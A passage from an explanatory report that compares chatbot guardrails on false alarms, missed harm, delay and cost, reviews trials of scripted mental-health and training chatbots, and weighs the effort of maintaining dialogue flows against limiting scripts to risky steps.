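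Most guardrails let nearly all the ordinary prompts through, with some large exceptions. By the same conversion, NeMo Guardrails blocked about a quarter of the prompts in one collection of ordinary prompts, and Amazon's Bedrock blocked about 94% in another. Many prompts in the second collection tell the chatbot to play a role, as some attacks do, which may be why Bedrock blocked them.

Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI and name its service among the balanced options. Members of the team also created SAGE. Their title also overstates the result. They argue that any reduction in missed harm must reduce usefulness, but a better guardrail can improve harm detection or usefulness without worsening the other. In *Exstill* (2026), a newer guard model flagged 9.8% of PHTest prompts, while three public models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. It flagged less than half as many as one of them,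 Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, and detected harm about as well. The trade-off applies most strongly to a developer who has already chosen a guardrail and can only adjust how strict it is.

### False alarms in professional subjects

Professionals often have good reasons to discuss fraud, forged evidence or malware, so their questions are a hard test for guardrails. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, including law, finance, education and human resources. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from real policies and had language models write examples that broke each rule. For each unsafe example, they also made a safe one on the same topic.

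On average, the guardrails caught 47.9% of the unsafe social media examples, and 70.1% of the examples they flagged were unsafe. Since half the examples were safe, these averages imply that the guardrails wrongly flagged roughly 20% of the safe ones. They missed unsafe examples more often than they flagged safe ones, which the researchers call a conservative bias. But a guardrail that wrongly flags 20% of safe messages would still be unusable for a chatbot whose users mostly send harmless ones.

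The averages hide large differences. The table gives three results for legal content, with false-alarm rates estimated from the published scores.

| Guardrail | Unsafe legal examples caught | Safe legal examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2 | 87% | about 90% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 74% | about 11% |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 33% | about 11% |

LlamaGuard 2 flagged nearly everything, so its high catch rate is little evidence that it can tell harmful content from harmless content. Granite Guardian caught more than twice as much harmful content as Bedrock, with about the same rate of false alarms.

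The same guardrail can look too strict in one test and too lax in another. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guardrails, found that Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. In *POLY-GUARD*, the smaller ShieldGemma model caught none of the unsafe examples in law or finance. The two tests use different definitions of harm and possibly different settings. A bank therefore can't learn its own false-alarm rate from a published benchmark and needs to test the guardrail on a sample of its customers' messages.

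### Delay and running cost

In 2023, Rebedea and colleagues reported that a reply from NeMo Guardrails took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain reply from the same model. The toolkit may call the model three times for one reply, and the calls must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. The prompts are also longer because they include the developer's examples.

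Messages that match a flow need fewer calls. In the banking script, a question about the account balance needs one, and the overdraft question, which no flow covers, needs three. If 80% of messages were of the first kind and 20% of the second, the average would be

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 calls.

Good coverage therefore removes most of the extra cost, and the customers who wait longest are those whose requests nobody planned for.

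Since version 0.6.0, developers have been able to switch on a mode that performs all three steps in one call, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*. NVIDIA says this reduces delay in typical chatbots that answer from documents, but doesn't give a figure. In this mode, the model can propose only messages as next steps, so it couldn't decide to run a program such as `get_balance` for a request without a flow. Matching messages by vector search alone also saves a call, but it needs enough examples to work well. NVIDIA says version 0.18.0 also let the toolkit store and reuse results from guardrail models.

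Some of the newest ways to reduce delay aren't available to chatbots with dialogue flows. IORails, the engine that runs only checks, can screen a message while the main model writes its reply. NVIDIA says the engine discards the reply if the message fails the check. Harmless messages get faster answers, but the operator also pays for the discarded replies.

Checks alone add less delay than three chained calls. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a test of 215 interactions with a company chatbot that ran on Llama 3.1 70B:

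| Checks | Average delay | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds | 75.0% |
| Content moderation | 1.29 seconds | 83.0% |
| Also detection of attacks | 1.36 seconds | 89.1% |
| Also limits on topic | 1.44 seconds | 98.9% |

The full set of checks made replies 58% slower, and most of the delay came with the first check. NVIDIA concludes that a half-second delay is acceptable. But the published results don't include how many harmless messages the checks blocked, which may matter more to customers than the delay.

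Checking a reply adds further delay, because chatbots usually display text as the model writes it. According to NVIDIA, its NeMo Guardrails toolkit by default holds the reply back until the model has finished and the checks have passed. Developers can instead have the toolkit check the reply in chunks of 200 tokens (short pieces of text). In that mode, the toolkit by default shows each chunk before checking it, so a customer may read a harmful sentence that the toolkit rejects a moment later.

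Newer checks can keep up with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured checks that took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, faster than either of two Llama models produced text. Others remain slow. *AERIC* (2026) compared different checks on the same small model, and the average time for a short reply ranged from 1.2 seconds with its own method to 3.7 seconds with the slowest.

### Whether scripted chatbots help people

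False alarms and delays matter only if the chatbot is useful, and researchers have measured usefulness most often in mental health. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants, mostly aged 15 to 39. Eighteen of the chatbots followed rules, and three generated their replies. The other ten were "retrieval-based", here meaning that software analysed the message and picked a stored reply instead of writing new text as a grounded chatbot does.

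Across all types, people who used a chatbot ended up 0.35 standard deviations less distressed than people in the control groups. That is about 2 points on a questionnaire where scores typically vary by 6 points around the average.

The generative chatbots had the largest effect on overall distress. For depression, the retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest and most reliable effect, and the rule-based ones had a smaller but statistically significant effect. The generative chatbots may have had a large effect on depression, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Feng and colleagues conclude that the retrieval-based systems were the most consistent.

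This is weak evidence for choosing one design over another. The review excluded trials that compared two chatbots, so the differences between chatbot types could come from the participants, the therapy or the length of treatment. Feng and colleagues rated 25 of the 31 trials at high risk of bias, and the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. The three generative trials also provide little evidence about current models.

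Still, both the rule-based and the retrieval-based chatbots used stored replies. If the difference between them is real, a chatbot may be less helpful because it matches replies to messages too rigidly, rather than because its wording is prepared. That would fit the Woebot trial, where users accepted 98% of the generative version's summaries and 69% of the rules-based version's.

In ten of the 14 trials that collected open comments, users complained about repetitive or rigid conversations, and in six they complained that the chatbot couldn't handle unexpected answers. In 17 of the 31 trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out.

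### A scripted child with generated wording

A training system for a Dutch children's helpline shows how a developer can allow freer wording while keeping the conversation structured. Its chatbot, Lilobot, plays a child who is being bullied at school, and a trainee counsellor tries to help. The trainee has to follow five phases, from building trust to closing the conversation. Fixed rules track what the child believes and wants, and the child may leave if the trainee skips a phase.

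Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, added the language model Llama 3.2 to identify the trainee's intent, phrase the child's reply based on four prepared examples, and answer freely when no intent matched. When an intent matched, the rules still determined how the child's beliefs and wishes changed.

Thirty-seven people tried the original and the hybrid version for 15 minutes each, in random order, and 26 preferred the hybrid. On a scale from −3 to +3, they rated its behaviour as more human-like (0.79 against 0.35) and had a more positive attitude towards it (0.86 against 0.13). The difference in engagement was small and uncertain. The hybrid took 15 to 25 seconds to reply, and the researchers slowed the original down to match. Sixteen participants mentioned delays.

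The experiment suggests that generated wording can make a scripted chatbot more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show what the script contributed, because no version let the model run the whole conversation. The participants were graduates recruited online rather than helpline volunteers, and the researchers didn't measure what participants learned. An invented detail also matters less from a chatbot playing a child than from a bank's chatbot.

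### Writing and maintaining flows

Lilobot recognises 38 intents and relies on more than 2,000 example phrases, or about 53 per intent. At that rate, a bank chatbot that handles 80 kinds of request would need about 4,200. NeMo Guardrails can work with far fewer, since Rebedea and colleagues recommend at least three per canonical form. Language models also save work on phrasing, but Al Owayyed and colleagues note that someone still has to design the rules and the conversation's structure.

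Each additional flow tends to serve fewer people than the last. Suppose customers make 1,000 kinds of request, and the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. Flows for the 80 most common kinds would then cover about 66% of messages. To cover 90%, the bank would need about 470 flows, almost six times as many.

Flows also need upkeep when the software changes, not just when the bank's policies do. According to NVIDIA, version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails renamed several of the outside checks that flows can call, so developers had to edit any flows that used the old names.

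The work can still be manageable for a narrow service, as it was for Tessa's researchers, but maintaining 470 flows on changing subjects would take much more effort.

### Limiting scripts to risky steps

Defenders of scripts reply that nobody needs 470 flows. A bank can script transfers, legal notices and replies to people in crisis, and leave everything else to a model. Most customers would then never get a rigid reply, and the bank would maintain only a few flows. Salesforce's example of a bank transfer in Agent Script follows this approach.

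Critics answer that risk often appears where nobody planned a step for it. A system that relies on a list of flows would classify a customer's question about what happens to his debts if he dies as ordinary banking. Tessa praised a user who mentioned not eating in response to an exercise about healthy goals, where its designers had no reason to expect a crisis.

The defenders have a strong case when the safeguard applies to actions, such as transfers. A program can detect every attempted transfer, however the conversation led to it, so the safeguard doesn't depend on understanding the customer. It also doesn't cause false alarms in conversations without a transfer.

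Scripted replies to dangerous messages are different, because the chatbot has to recognise the danger from the words. To catch it wherever it appears, the bank has to screen every message, including harmless ones. Even if the bank scripts only one crisis reply, at a 2% false-alarm rate about 200 of every 10,000 customers would get that reply by mistake. Having fewer scripts wouldn't prevent these mistakes, but the bank can make them less harmful by showing the helpline and still answering the question.
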